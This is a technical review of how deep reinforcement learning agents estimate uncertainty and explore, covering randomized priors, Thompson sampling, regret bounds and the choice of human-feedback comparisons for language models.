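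| Room | Expected value of the plan | Variance due to the next step | Variance of the long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.05 | 0 | 16.4 |
| Second | 4.5 | 0 | 20.25 |
| Third | 5 | 25 | 25 |

Walking from the first room adds no variance, because the agent has already learned that this gives no reward and leads to the second room. If all the networks in an ensemble train on the same target for walking, 0.9 times a shared estimate of the second room's value, their predictions will converge. An exploration rule based on the differences between those predictions will then choose the certain 5 coins over walking, which seems certain to be worth 4.05, and the agent will never reach the lever.

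The long-run variance is the lever's variance of 25, multiplied by 0.9² for each step back from the lever. Under Thompson sampling, the lever is worth 10 coins and the plan 8.1 in half the draws from this wider posterior, so the agent soon crosses two rooms without reward to find out what the lever pays. Researchers call this deep exploration. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) makes the same point about targets that add up k observed rewards before using the agent's own estimate. A model of such targets captures only the uncertainty of the first k steps.

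Even an agent with the right uncertainty about the second room can lose it on the way to the first. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how this happens when a network learns a mean and a spread by minimising the squared error. Let Y be the uncertain target, with mean μ_Y and variance σ_Y², and let X be an independent prediction with mean μ and variance σ². Then

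E[(X − Y)²] = (μ − μ_Y)² + σ² + σ_Y²

Any spread in the prediction adds to the loss, so training drives σ to zero, however uncertain the target is.

### Dropout and plain ensembles

The spread in dropout's predictions comes from switching off units at random, at a rate the designer usually fixes. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that this spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Training minimises an average loss over the data, and copying every observation a thousand times leaves that average unchanged. The best weights and the spread therefore stay the same, whereas a posterior would become much narrower.

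Suppose a network predicts a lever's average payment by adding up 100 units, each of which is randomly switched off half the time and doubled the rest of the time. If the observed payments average 5 coins, the squared error is smallest when all units contribute equally. The prediction then has a mean of 4.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.5, whether the agent has pulled the lever ten times or 10,000 times. But for a lever that pays 0 or 10 coins at random, the standard error of the average payment falls from about 1.6 after ten pulls to 0.05 after 10,000.

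Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer call their lemma "somewhat contrived", and it does not cover versions of dropout that tune the dropout rate to the data. They note that tuning improves the approximation in the limit, but with no guarantee of how quickly.

An ensemble's members differ because they start from different random weights and, in many designs, train on different random subsets of the data. Their predictions converge where the data constrain them. The ensemble represents uncertainty poorly when every observed reward is zero, because every subset then contains only zeros and resampling creates no disagreement. Each network can fit its data by predicting zero everywhere, even for actions the agent has never tried. The random starting weights provide some initial disagreement, but nothing preserves it as the networks generalise from visited states to unvisited ones. An agent in a large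 environment with a single distant reward may therefore stop exploring before it finds that reward.

### Randomized prior functions

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer solve this problem by giving each member k a second network, p_k, with fixed random weights. The member's prediction is the sum f_k + p_k. Training adjusts f_k to offset p_k where there are data. Elsewhere the members' predictions still differ, and some are high enough to be worth checking.

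For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure can produce exact samples from the posterior if each member also has its own noisy copy of the data and a penalty that keeps f_k small. Suppose the agent's prior for a lever's average payment has a variance of 25, and individual payments vary around that average with the same variance. After n pulls, a member's prediction still contains 1/(n + 1) of its original random value. The variance across members is 25/(n + 1), which equals the posterior variance under Bayes' rule. It falls from 25 before the first pull to 2.5 after nine. With deep networks, the match is no longer exact.

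Each member trains on its own target, r + γ max (f_k + p_k)(s′,a′), which carries the spread in values across several steps. A member that values the lever at 9 coins will value the plan at 8.1 in the second room and 7.29 in the first. Another member's values might be 2, 1.8 and 1.62. The members therefore still disagree in the first room, and each member's values are consistent from one room to the next. The agent picks one member at random for each game and follows it to the end, as in bootstrapped DQN, the ensemble method this one builds on.

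Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer tested ensembles with fixed random networks on a grid with N rows. The agent falls one row per step and moves left or right, and which of its two actions moves it right varies randomly from state to state. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and the agent reaches the reward of 1 only by moving right at every step. Random exploration takes on the order of 2^N games to find the reward. A 20-member ensemble with fixed random networks solved even the largest grids, with N near 60, and the number of games it needed grew roughly as N³. Ensembles without these networks did not scale to such sizes, and pulling each member's weights back towards their random starting values helped little. In a version of cartpole where the agent must swing the pole up and is penalised for moving, only the ensemble with fixed random networks earned a positive total reward.

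### One network with a random index

An ensemble needs a full network for every sample. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general design, in which a network f(x, z) takes a random index z as an extra input. The variation in its output across values of z, for the same x, represents epistemic uncertainty. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes an ensemble as the special case in which z is the index of one of the K members, chosen at random. Dropout also fits this design if z determines which units are off.

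The index lets the network make joint predictions, which can distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty when a single probability cannot. Suppose a network gives a drawing even odds of being labelled a rabbit or a duck. Labels from two people will match half the time if people are evenly split, but every time if everyone uses the same label and the network has not learned which. Osband, Wen and colleagues prove that a model can score well on single predictions and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses, whereas a small error on joint predictions guarantees near-optimal decisions.

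Their own design, the epinet, adds a small network to an ordinary one. The small network takes z and the larger network's internal features as input, and has a trainable part and a fixed random part. As with randomized prior functions, the fixed part makes predictions vary with z, and training reduces this variation by teaching the trainable part to cancel the fixed part's output for every z. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a standard classifier with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, while using fewer parameters than two such classifiers. This test again used fixed labels rather than bootstrapped targets.

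### Sampling the weights

Other methods start with one trained network and ask which nearby weights also fit the data. A Laplace approximation treats the posterior over the weights as a Gaussian centred on the trained ones. In the version by Schmitt and colleagues, the agent draws each weight as

θ′ = θ + z / √(nω(f + ε))

where z is standard normal noise, n is the number of steps taken so far and f is a running average of the squared gradient for that weight. The designer sets the scale ω and the small constant ε, which prevents division by zero. If changing a weight would noticeably worsen the fit, f is large and the weight has little room to vary. The spread comes from weights that the data leave loose, and its variance shrinks as 1/n.

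The constant ε makes the standard deviation of a weight shrink even when the agent has learned nothing about that weight. If no data bear on the weight, f is zero and the standard deviation is 1/√(nωε), which falls with every step. An agent that spends a long time in familiar rooms could therefore grow more confident about an unfamiliar one.

Schmitt and colleagues also draw new weights for each training update and use them to compute the target, so that uncertainty about later states enters the estimates for earlier ones. On Deep Sea, a benchmark grid like the one described above, their agent explored as effectively as bootstrapped DQN and needed one extra gradient calculation per update.

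Langevin methods avoid the Gaussian assumption by adding noise to the training itself. If U(θ) is the negative logarithm of the posterior, each update is

θ ← θ − η ∇U(θ) + √(2η) ξ

where η is the step size and ξ is standard normal noise. With small steps and enough of them, the weights wander through the posterior and visit each region in proportion to its probability. The noise stays the same size throughout training. The spread shrinks because the gradient, which sums over the data, pulls more strongly towards the best fit as data accumulate. For a lever whose payments have a variance of 25, and with no prior, the estimate settles into a variance of 25/n.

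*Provable and Practical* (Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues, 2023) combined Langevin noise with Adam, a standard optimiser, and matched or exceeded leading methods on several Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. The method still depends on reaching enough of the posterior in the available steps. *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Vaart, 2026), a doctoral thesis, trained an ensemble with Langevin steps and a procedure that compares and resamples its members. With the Langevin steps alone, the agent never found a reward, which van der Vaart suggests was because the steps could not keep the members diverse enough.

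### Passing uncertainty back from later states

It is also possible to calculate the long-run variance directly, without sampling value functions. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, define a quantity u that obeys the same kind of recursion as the action value:

u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + γ² E[u(s′,a′)]

The local term ν(s,a) is the uncertainty about this step's reward and next state. The discount factor appears squared because multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². With a local term of 25 for the lever and 0 for each walk, the equation gives the values 25, 20.25 and 16.4 in the table above.

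In a table-based model, ν is at most a constant divided by the number of visits to a state-action pair, so u falls as the agent gathers data on that pair and the ones that follow it. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is an upper bound on the posterior variance of a fixed policy's action values if rewards are bounded and the agent never returns to a state within an episode.

Many earlier methods added a bonus to each step's reward in proportion to its standard deviation. These bonuses grow too large over long paths. Suppose one action leads to a single reward with variance σ², and another leads to H independent rewards with variance σ²/H each. After n tries of each action, the agent's estimate of either total has variance σ²/n. The step-by-step bonuses sum to σ/√n for the first action but σ√(H/n) for the second, which is about three times too large when H = 10. The agent therefore keeps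 returning to the long path after it has learned enough about it.

For Atari, O'Donoghue and colleagues gave a DQN a second output that learns the uncertainty u, and estimated the local term from the network's last-layer features. They call this version a heuristic because it breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. The agent adds noise to each action value, with variance proportional to u, and takes the action with the highest total. Over 57 games, the median score was 126% of a human baseline when the uncertainty target spanned 150 steps and 95% when it spanned one step, compared with 79% for DQN and 77% for DQN with a step-by-step bonus.

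### Why correct variances are not enough

*Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018) proves that correct estimates of these variances are neither sufficient nor necessary for exploring by posterior sampling. They are not sufficient because the agent also needs draws that are consistent from one state to the next. Suppose reaching a reward requires L correct choices in a row, and the agent draws the value of every action independently. If the draws for the actions in each state are symmetric around the same number, as they may be before the agent has seen any reward, then each correct choice has a probability of at most one half. Whatever the variances, the chance of reaching the reward is then at most 2^−L, no better than tossing a coin at each step. For L = 20, that is about one in a million.

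The variances also do not need to be correct, because the agent's actions depend only on the ranking of the sampled values. Halving every sampled value would divide all the variances by four without changing the agent's behaviour.

Janz and colleagues use successor features to restore the agreement between states. Successor features count how much of each feature of the environment the agent expects to meet later, discounted by time. The action value is Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a) · w, where ψ contains these counts and w contains the reward for each feature. The agent keeps a posterior over w. In the three-room game, the count for the lever is 0.81 in the first room, 0.9 in the second and 1 in the third. A draw of w that sets the lever's reward to 10 coins therefore raises the value of the plan in all three rooms, and the variances are the same as in the table.

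Agents were tested on a series of branching choices with shuffled actions, where only one sequence led to a reward. Those that used the uncertainty Bellman equation did no better than random exploration. Successor uncertainties and bootstrapped DQN both solved long sequences, although bootstrapped DQN needed about 25 times as much computation. Janz and colleagues explain why earlier experiments missed the fault. In many of them, the same action was correct in every state, so an agent could succeed by picking one action at random and repeating it.

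On 49 Atari games, successor uncertainties reached a median of 2.09 times the human score, compared with 1.60 for bootstrapped DQN without random priors and 1.07 for the uncertainty Bellman equation. But on Montezuma's Revenge, where hundreds of steps can pass between rewards, it scored 0, while the uncertainty Bellman equation scored about 500. The method has a posterior over rewards but uses a single best estimate of the transitions, so it leaves out uncertainty about, for example, whether a door leads to the lever.

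### When repeated updates settle

All these deep methods alternate between two operations: fitting a distribution to the current targets, and replacing the targets with values from the new distribution. It is not obvious that this process ever settles. Van der Vaart represents one round of it as an epistemic Bellman operator. The operator takes a distribution over complete sets of action values, draws a set Q, applies the usual update B and adds noise ε for the local uncertainty:

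Q_new = B(Q) + ε

The result is a new distribution over action values. Van der Vaart proves that if B brings any two sets of values closer together, as the standard Bellman update does, then the operator brings any two distributions closer together. With a fixed dataset and noise independent of Q, repeated rounds therefore converge to the same distribution from any starting point.

For a fixed policy and noise with mean zero, the mean of that distribution is the ordinary solution for the action values. Its covariance matrix Σ satisfies

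Σ = γ² P Σ Pᵀ + Σ_ε

where P contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next and Σ_ε is the covariance of the noise. This is close to the uncertainty Bellman equation, but it also tracks how the errors in different states are related. Suppose a step leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, and the values of the two rooms are independent with a variance of 25 each. The uncertainty Bellman equation averages the variances and passes on 25γ². The variance of the average is only 12.5γ², which is what the covariance formula passes on.

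The theorem guarantees that the process converges, but the accuracy of the resulting distribution depends on the assumed noise. The distribution can also be biased if the agent uses the same draw to choose the best action in the next state and to value it. The agent then tends to choose actions that the draw overestimates, which raises the targets, much as in Q-learning. In van der Vaart's experiment on a small table-based problem, the overestimate grew in proportion to the noise. Choosing the action with one draw and valuing it with a second, independent draw removed the bias. Van der Vaart conjectures that this corrected version also converges, but does not prove it.

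### DEVOTE

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues studied why networks with random priors still explore unreliably (*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, 2026). They identified three failures, proposed a remedy for each and combined the remedies in an agent called DEVOTE.

The first failure concerns the random functions used as priors. In a regression task with three clusters of data, both a plain ensemble and one with ordinary random networks as priors gave low uncertainty in the gaps between clusters, where their predictions were wrong. The random networks were almost straight lines over the range of this task, and a trainable network that cancels a line at the clusters will probably cancel it in between as well. Diaz-Bone and colleagues instead build each prior from many cosine waves with random frequencies and phases, with a length scale that sets how quickly the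 function varies. With these priors, the spread of the ensemble's predictions grows with distance from the data.

On eight standard regression datasets, the spread from the new cosine priors picked out unfamiliar inputs with large errors better than the spread from ordinary random networks or a plain ensemble. The scores were 0.844, 0.749 and 0.734 respectively, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cosine priors were less good at predicting how large the error would be. Their spread had a correlation of 0.18 with the size of the error, while the plain ensemble's had the highest, at 0.30.

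The second failure appears when the targets are bootstrapped. If the prediction is a trainable part f plus a fixed prior g, then f trains as if the reward were

r + γ g(s′,a′) − g(s,a)

Suppose a walk between two rooms gives no reward, and the prior g is 2 in the first room and −3 in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the effective reward for training f is 0.9 × (−3) − 2 = −4.7. If learning were exact, f + g would still equal Q, because f = Q − g solves the altered problem. But a real network makes errors in fitting the random function, and bootstrapping spreads them to other states.

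DEVOTE splits the trainable part into three networks with separate losses. A base network learns values from the real rewards alone. A corrector learns to output −g in states the agent has visited, so that g plus the corrector is near zero there. A third network adds up the values of g plus the corrector further along the path. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested this on fixed policies with three random seeds. In cartpole, the new losses improved the uncertainty estimates at every length scale. On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, they helped only at length scales of 2.5 and above.

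The final agent uses the absolute value of each leftover, which improved exploration further but changed what the third network measures. Absolute values cannot cancel along a path the way signed leftovers and independent errors can. Their total is a bonus for reachable novelty, not a draw from a posterior, and it resembles the sum of standard deviations that O'Donoghue and colleagues found too large for long paths. DEVOTE adds this bonus to the estimated value and maximises the sum, so it explores by optimism instead of Thompson sampling.

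The third failure is a loss of plasticity, in which a network trained for a long time adapts poorly to new targets. Exploration keeps changing the targets because regions stop being novel as the agent visits them. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, an agent explored one arm and then stayed there while more and more of its network's units became nearly inactive. The remedy is to mix the weights with fresh random ones at regular intervals, and stronger mixing led the agent to cover more of the maze. Moderate mixing almost eliminated the inactive units, but the agent still explored too little, so inactive units are only part of the explanation. DEVOTE resets only the network that adds up novelty and the one that chooses exploratory actions, which protects what the agent has learned about rewards.

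Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with four other agents in five environments, with five seeds each. All the agents built on SAC, a method for continuous actions that trains one network to choose actions and another to value them. The first of the four was plain SAC. The second used random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching states where a trained network fails to match a fixed random one. The third computed its bonus from a learned model of the environment. The fourth used Thompson sampling. It had an ensemble with ordinary random priors and followed one member per game.

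| Environment | Measure | DEVOTE | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea, 50 × 50 | States reached, no reward | Level with the best | Little gain over SAC |
| Spiral maze | States reached, no reward | Best | Good |
| Cheetah | States reached, no reward | Best | Little gain over SAC |
| AntMaze | Return | Best | Did not solve the task |
| PickAndPlace | Return | Best | Below DEVOTE |

In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot earns rewards for moving towards a goal, but a wall blocks the direct route. In PickAndPlace, a robot arm earns rewards for lifting a cube but must discover where to put it. Random network distillation also solved AntMaze, but in PickAndPlace it moved the cube through fewer positions than plain SAC did.

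Removing the parts of DEVOTE one at a time showed that their importance varied between environments. The separate losses helped in all three tests without reward. Resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the unexplored region keeps moving. The cosine priors and the separate losses mattered more for Cheetah. The choice of prior made little difference in Deep Sea because every state there has its own input, so almost any random function can tell the states apart.

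DEVOTE's performance also depended heavily on the length scale in the spiral maze and Cheetah, where the best values were 1 and 7.5 respectively. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length scale separately for each environment from four candidates after trial runs, while the other agents kept shared settings. This extra tuning may account for some of DEVOTE's lead.

The Thompson sampling agent had none of the three remedies, so its weak results are not clear evidence that sampling is worse than optimism. The Deep Sea result also need not contradict Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer's success on the same kind of grid, because their agents had up to 500,000 games and a reward to find, while this comparison ran for 500,000 steps, or 10,000 games, with no reward.

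## Thompson sampling over action values

Thompson sampling is the oldest rule for choosing actions using a posterior over their values. W. R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for allocating patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. Researchers largely ignored it until experiments decades later showed how well it worked.

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, explain the algorithm for a bandit whose actions either succeed or fail. For each action, the agent keeps a posterior over the unknown success rate. With a uniform prior, this posterior is a beta distribution, and two counts describe it completely: one plus the number of successes and one plus the number of failures. In each round, the agent

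1. draws one success rate for each action from that action's posterior,
2. takes the action with the highest draw, and
3. adds 1 to that action's count of successes or failures.

Suppose the agent has tried two actions 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling then picks the first action 82% of the time, the third 18% of the time and the second almost never. These percentages are the posterior probabilities that each action is the best. A greedy agent would keep choosing the first action. An epsilon-greedy agent would explore the second action as often as the third, even though the second is almost certainly worse than the first.

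Russo and colleagues warn that a Thompson sampling agent draws plausible success rates, not plausible outcomes. An agent that drew outcomes would explore because of aleatoric uncertainty. Choosing between only the first two actions, it would draw a success for the second and a failure for the first in 16% of rounds, and the same outcome for both in 48%. If it broke ties at random, it would pick the worse action 40% of the time, and more data would not change that. Draws from the posterior over success rates move closer to the true rates as data accumulate, so the Thompson sampling agent gradually stops exploring.

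### Drawing an environment or a value function

In a sequential problem, the value of an action depends on what happens afterwards, so a draw has to cover later states as well. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analyses an algorithm that Malcolm Strens proposed in 2000 and calls it posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL). At the start of each episode (one game from beginning to end), the agent draws a complete environment from its posterior, including every reward and transition probability. It computes the best policy for that environment, follows it for the whole episode and then updates the posterior.

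The last room of the three-room game is a one-step example. The agent chooses between 5 coins and the lever, which pays the same amount every time, either 0 or 10 coins. Until the agent first pulls the lever, it draws a value of 10 in half of the games, and in those games it pulls. If the lever pays 10, the agent passes it up once on average before its first pull, which costs 5 coins. If the lever pays nothing, the agent loses 5 coins on its only pull. Either way, the total expected regret is at most 5 coins, however many games follow.

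PSRL requires a model of the environment and a new optimal policy for every draw, which is rarely practical in large problems. *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents an approximation that keeps the learned model but scales to deep networks. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), Osband, Van Roy and colleagues develop another approach, in which the agent draws a value function directly and acts greedily on it. The agent can make such a draw by adding random noise to every recorded reward and refitting the value function to the altered data. If the noise has a variance of 25 and the agent has pulled a lever n times, the noise in its average payment has a variance of 25/n, so the draws vary less as the data accumulate.

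Bootstrapped DQN applies this idea to deep networks by training K value functions at once. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) describes an Atari version in which the value functions share the layers that process the screen, but each has its own output branch, called a head. The method is named after the statistical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by refitting a model to random resamples of the data. To imitate this resampling, the agent stores each step with a mask, a list of K zeros and ones that determines which heads train on that step. As in the version with fixed random networks from the previous section, each head learns from targets computed from its own value estimates, and the agent follows one randomly chosen head for a whole episode.

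In 2016, Osband, Blundell and colleagues tested bootstrapped DQN with ten heads on 49 Atari games. It reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, but their peak scores were roughly similar. The extra heads added less than 20% to the running time. On Montezuma's Revenge, bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames but did not learn properly from the discovery. DQN had found no reward after 200 million frames.

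Performance was similar whatever share of the data the masks gave each head, so in the main Atari tests every head trained on all of it. The heads still differed because they started from random weights and had separate targets, and the separate targets could amplify small initial differences. The fixed random networks were a later attempt to make this diversity more reliable.

### Keeping one draw for a whole episode

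An agent with a correct posterior can still fail to explore if it draws a new sample from it at every step. Suppose there is no discounting, and the choice between 5 coins and the lever now comes in the last of 20 rooms. In each of the first 19 rooms, the agent can take 5 coins, which ends the game, or walk on for no reward. To pull the lever, it must pass up the coins 20 times in a row.

An agent that keeps one draw for the whole game reaches the lever in half of its games, because the lever pays 10 in half of its draws. An agent that makes a new draw in each room keeps walking only while its latest draw has the lever paying 10. It needs 20 such draws in a row, which has a probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million, as in the successor-uncertainties example. The agent in that example drew the actions' values separately, whereas this agent's draws are each consistent from room to room,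 but it doesn't follow any of them long enough to reach the lever.

Osband, Blundell and colleagues tested this on chains of states with a large reward at the far end. They compared bootstrapped DQN with one agent that picked a new head at every step and another that followed the majority vote of its heads. All three used the same network architecture, but only bootstrapped DQN kept learning efficiently as the chains grew longer.

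A drawback of keeping a draw is that a PSRL agent follows its plan until the next draw, even if observations halfway through the episode show that the plan will fail. The start of each episode is a natural time to draw again, but in a task that never ends, the designer has to choose how long the agent keeps each draw.

### Joint and separate draws

The values of different actions in the same state also need to be consistent with one another. Suppose the posterior means of two action values are 1 and 0.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the second action when its draw is higher. The difference between the two draws has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of

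σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂ = 2(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the draws. With independent draws, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation of the difference is 1.41, so the agent picks the second action 36% of the time. With a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation is 0.14 and the agent picks the second action about 0.02% of the time.

High correlations arise when actions lead to nearly the same place. Suppose an agent can enter an unexplored room through either of two doors, one free and the other costing half a coin. It may have no idea what the room is worth, but it knows that the free door is better. An agent that draws the two values separately will often pay the half coin and learn only what it could have learned for free.

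Drawing each action's value separately can also make an unknown place look too attractive, because the agent acts on the highest draw. Suppose ten doors lead to the same room, with no penalty for using any of them, and a known alternative is worth one standard deviation more than the room's expected value. A joint draw, which gives all ten doors the same value, exceeds the alternative 16% of the time, but with ten separate draws, at least one exceeds it 82% of the time.

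PSRL and bootstrapped DQN draw the values of all actions jointly, from a single sampled environment or head. UA-DQN draws each action's value separately at every step, from that action's own normal distribution, so its draws are not consistent between actions or over time.

On MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, Clements and colleagues found that UA-DQN without the risk penalty still outperformed bootstrapped DQN. This suggests that an agent can do well on some games without exploring consistently over many steps. It does not show that separate draws are better than joint ones, because UA-DQN also learns quantiles, and QR-DQN, which learns quantiles but explores with epsilon-greedy, outperformed bootstrapped DQN on these games too.

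### Guarantees with an exact posterior

Theoretical guarantees for Thompson sampling limit how fast regret can grow. In the bounds below, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and T the total number of steps. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors. They all grow with the square root of T, so quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound on average regret per step.

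Osband, Van Roy and Russo bounded the Bayesian regret of PSRL, which is its average regret over environments drawn from the agent's prior. Their proof starts from the fact that, given the data so far, the true environment and the one PSRL samples have the same probability distribution. The best achievable return is therefore the same in both on average, so the expected regret equals the expected difference between the chosen policy's return in the sampled environment and its return in the true one.

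In the choice between 5 coins and the lever, the best return is 10 in half of the possible environments and 5 in the other half, for an average of 7.5. In the first game, the predicted return of the agent's chosen action also averages 7.5, but the agent earns only 5 on average because the lever is as likely to pay 0 as 10. The expected regret of 2.5 equals the difference between these predicted and actual averages. When the agent loses reward because it predicted too high a return for a policy, it also collects data about that policy.

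The 2013 bound was larger than the theoretical minimum, and for years it was unclear whether the gap came from PSRL itself or from the proof. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) settled the question by proving that the regret of unmodified PSRL grows at the best possible rate for any prior, in problems whose rules may differ from one step of an episode to the next. With 100 states, the main term of the new bound is ten times smaller than the 2013 bound.

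The analysis was difficult because one draw determines both the transition probabilities and the values of the states they lead to, so their errors depend on each other. Goo and Hong compare the drawn and true probabilities with the frequencies observed so far. This confines the dependence to a single term, the error in the observed frequencies multiplied by the difference between the drawn and true values. They show that this term is too small to change the main growth rate.

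*Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) studies a method closer to deep reinforcement learning, because it learns action values without a model of the environment. The paper's regret bound holds with high probability in any single environment, whereas a Bayesian bound holds only on average over the prior. If the Bayesian regret is 100, the regret in an environment with a prior probability of 1% could be as high as 10,000.

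| Algorithm | What the agent draws | Regret bound | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRL, 2013 proof | One environment per episode | HS√(AT) | On average over any prior |
| PSRL, 2026 proof | One environment per episode | H√(SAT) | On average over any prior |
| Q-learning with posterior sampling | One value per action at each step | H²√(SAT) | In any environment, with high probability |
| Best optimistic Q-learning method listed by Agrawal and colleagues | Nothing | H√(SAT) | In any environment, with high probability |

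Agrawal and colleagues' agent keeps a normal distribution for each action value, centred on the Q-learning estimate. Like UA-DQN, it draws a value for each action separately at every step, which seems to conflict with the 20-room example. However, the agent does not depend on a long run of lucky draws, because it deliberately raises its estimates. Every estimate starts at H, the highest possible value, and each target uses the highest of several draws for the action that looks best in the next state. Rarely visited rooms therefore raise the estimates for the actions that lead to them.

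The distributions in the proof are also very wide, with a variance of 64H³/(n + 1) after n visits. In a 20-step episode, no action can be worth more than 20, but the distribution for an untried action has a standard deviation of about 716. It stays above 20 until the agent has tried the action almost 1,280 times. These constants are chosen for the proof, and a practical agent would need much narrower distributions to benefit from what it has learned.

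A simpler version, which uses a single draw for the next state's value, performed better in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, but they could not prove a bound for it. Their type of proof requires the drawn value to sometimes be at least as high as the true value. Suppose this happens with probability 0.16 at the last step of an episode. One step earlier, it requires a high draw at both steps, so the probability is 0.16². Over ten steps, it falls to about one in 100 million. Using the highest of J draws everywhere would make high values likely, but it would also multiply the error bound by √J at each step, or by about 1,000 over 20 steps with J = 2.

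These theorems do not cover deep networks. Goo and Hong assume that the agent draws from the exact posterior and computes the exact best policy for each draw. They treat environments small enough to describe in a table and environments in which a limited number of unknown weights determine the transitions. Even in the small environments, the regret bound becomes useful only after many episodes. With 100 states, four actions and 20 steps per episode, its main term falls below the largest possible regret after about 8,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. A second term, which the table above leaves out, takes about 800,000 episodes to do so.

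*A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a form of posterior sampling can match the guarantees of optimistic methods for much more general value functions, but no computationally practical algorithm was known for settings this general. Deep agents also have to use an approximate posterior, and errors in it can increase regret.

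### Comparison with optimism

The main alternative to Thompson sampling is optimism. An agent that uses upper confidence bounds (UCB) adds a bonus to each action's estimate and takes the action with the highest total. For success rates, a standard bonus is √(1.5 log t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried that action. In the earlier example with three actions, the bonus is about 0.11 for the first action and 1.5 for the third. If the third action continues to succeed 40% of the time, the UCB agent will choose it every round until it has been tried about 120 times. The Thompson agent chooses it in 18% of rounds at first, then less often as the evidence against it grows.

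Bonuses can become far too large when a decision has many uncertain parts. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that recommends 100 out of 1,000 items, where each user clicks on the first item that appeals to them. Over 20,000 rounds, the total regret was 72 for Thompson sampling and 1,223 for standard UCB. The UCB agent values a list as if all 100 items were as appealing as the data allow, which is very unlikely. Thompson sampling draws each item's appeal separately, so some draws are high and others low. Separate draws are correct here because the items' appeal is independent.

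Shrinking the bonus to suit this problem reduced UCB's regret to 115. With 10 recommendations out of 50 items, tuned versions of UCB sometimes matched or beat Thompson sampling. Much of the difference between the two methods therefore came from the size of the bonus. Among the Q-learning methods in the table of guarantees, an optimistic one also has the better bound. With deep networks, optimism also performed better in DEVOTE's results in the previous section, although the Thompson agent there had a weaker posterior.

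Thompson sampling and UCB are both heuristics. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that neither comes from dynamic programming, which could in principle calculate the value of each piece of information for later choices. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 levers gives a reward, and the agent can use a turn to read a sign that identifies it. A Thompson agent never reads the sign, because it acts as if the environment it has sampled were the true one, and in every such environment it already knows the right lever. Instead, it tries the levers one by one, which takes about 500 pulls on average. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues acknowledge that both rules can be much less efficient than other methods in problems with complex information structures.

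### Choosing comparisons for language models

Exploration also matters when developers train a language model with human feedback. A rater sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developers use it to train the language model to produce responses that people prefer. Usually the language model generates the two responses at random, regardless of how much the reward model would learn from the rater's choice.

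*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used double Thompson sampling to choose which two responses to send to a rater. A small language model, Gemini Nano, generated 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of ten small networks estimated the reward of each response. The agent picked one network at random and took the response with the highest estimated reward. It then picked networks at random until one gave a different response the highest estimate, and sent both responses to the rater. If 30 attempts produced no different response, the agent chose the second response at random.

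A rival method, infomax, picked the pair on which the networks disagreed most, measured by the variance of the predicted probability across networks. If every network gives the first response a 50% chance of winning, the variance is 0, even though raters are evenly split. If half of the networks give it a 90% chance and the other half 10%, the variance is 0.16, and one rater's choice will help show which networks are right.

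Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the performance that random selection reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used comparisons to gain information that did not help find good responses. For example, the networks may rank two poor responses differently, but double Thompson sampling will rarely select that pair because neither response is likely to get a network's highest score.

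The same experiments illustrate the value of joint predictions. The ensemble predicted individual choices about as well as a single reward model, but it was much better at predicting several choices together. It also beat the best single-model method, which chose responses at random, favoring those with high predicted reward.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to choosing the pair with the most uncertain preference. They used a nine-billion-parameter language model and an ensemble of 100 small networks with fixed random priors. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched conventional training on 200,000. They also project a thousandfold saving at one million comparisons, but they extrapolated this from much smaller experiments.

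Exploration explains only part of the tenfold saving. The new system also updated the language model after every batch of comparisons, while the conventional one collected all its data from the original model. A change to the training rule stopped performance from collapsing during these updates. Asghari and colleagues did not test Thompson sampling, so their result does not overturn the earlier ranking. Seeking information may also waste less effort in the newer system, because the candidates come from a language model that improves during training.

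Both studies replaced human raters with a larger reward model trained on human choices. Real raters may be less consistent or change their standards over time, and neither experiment measures how much of the saving would remain if they did.
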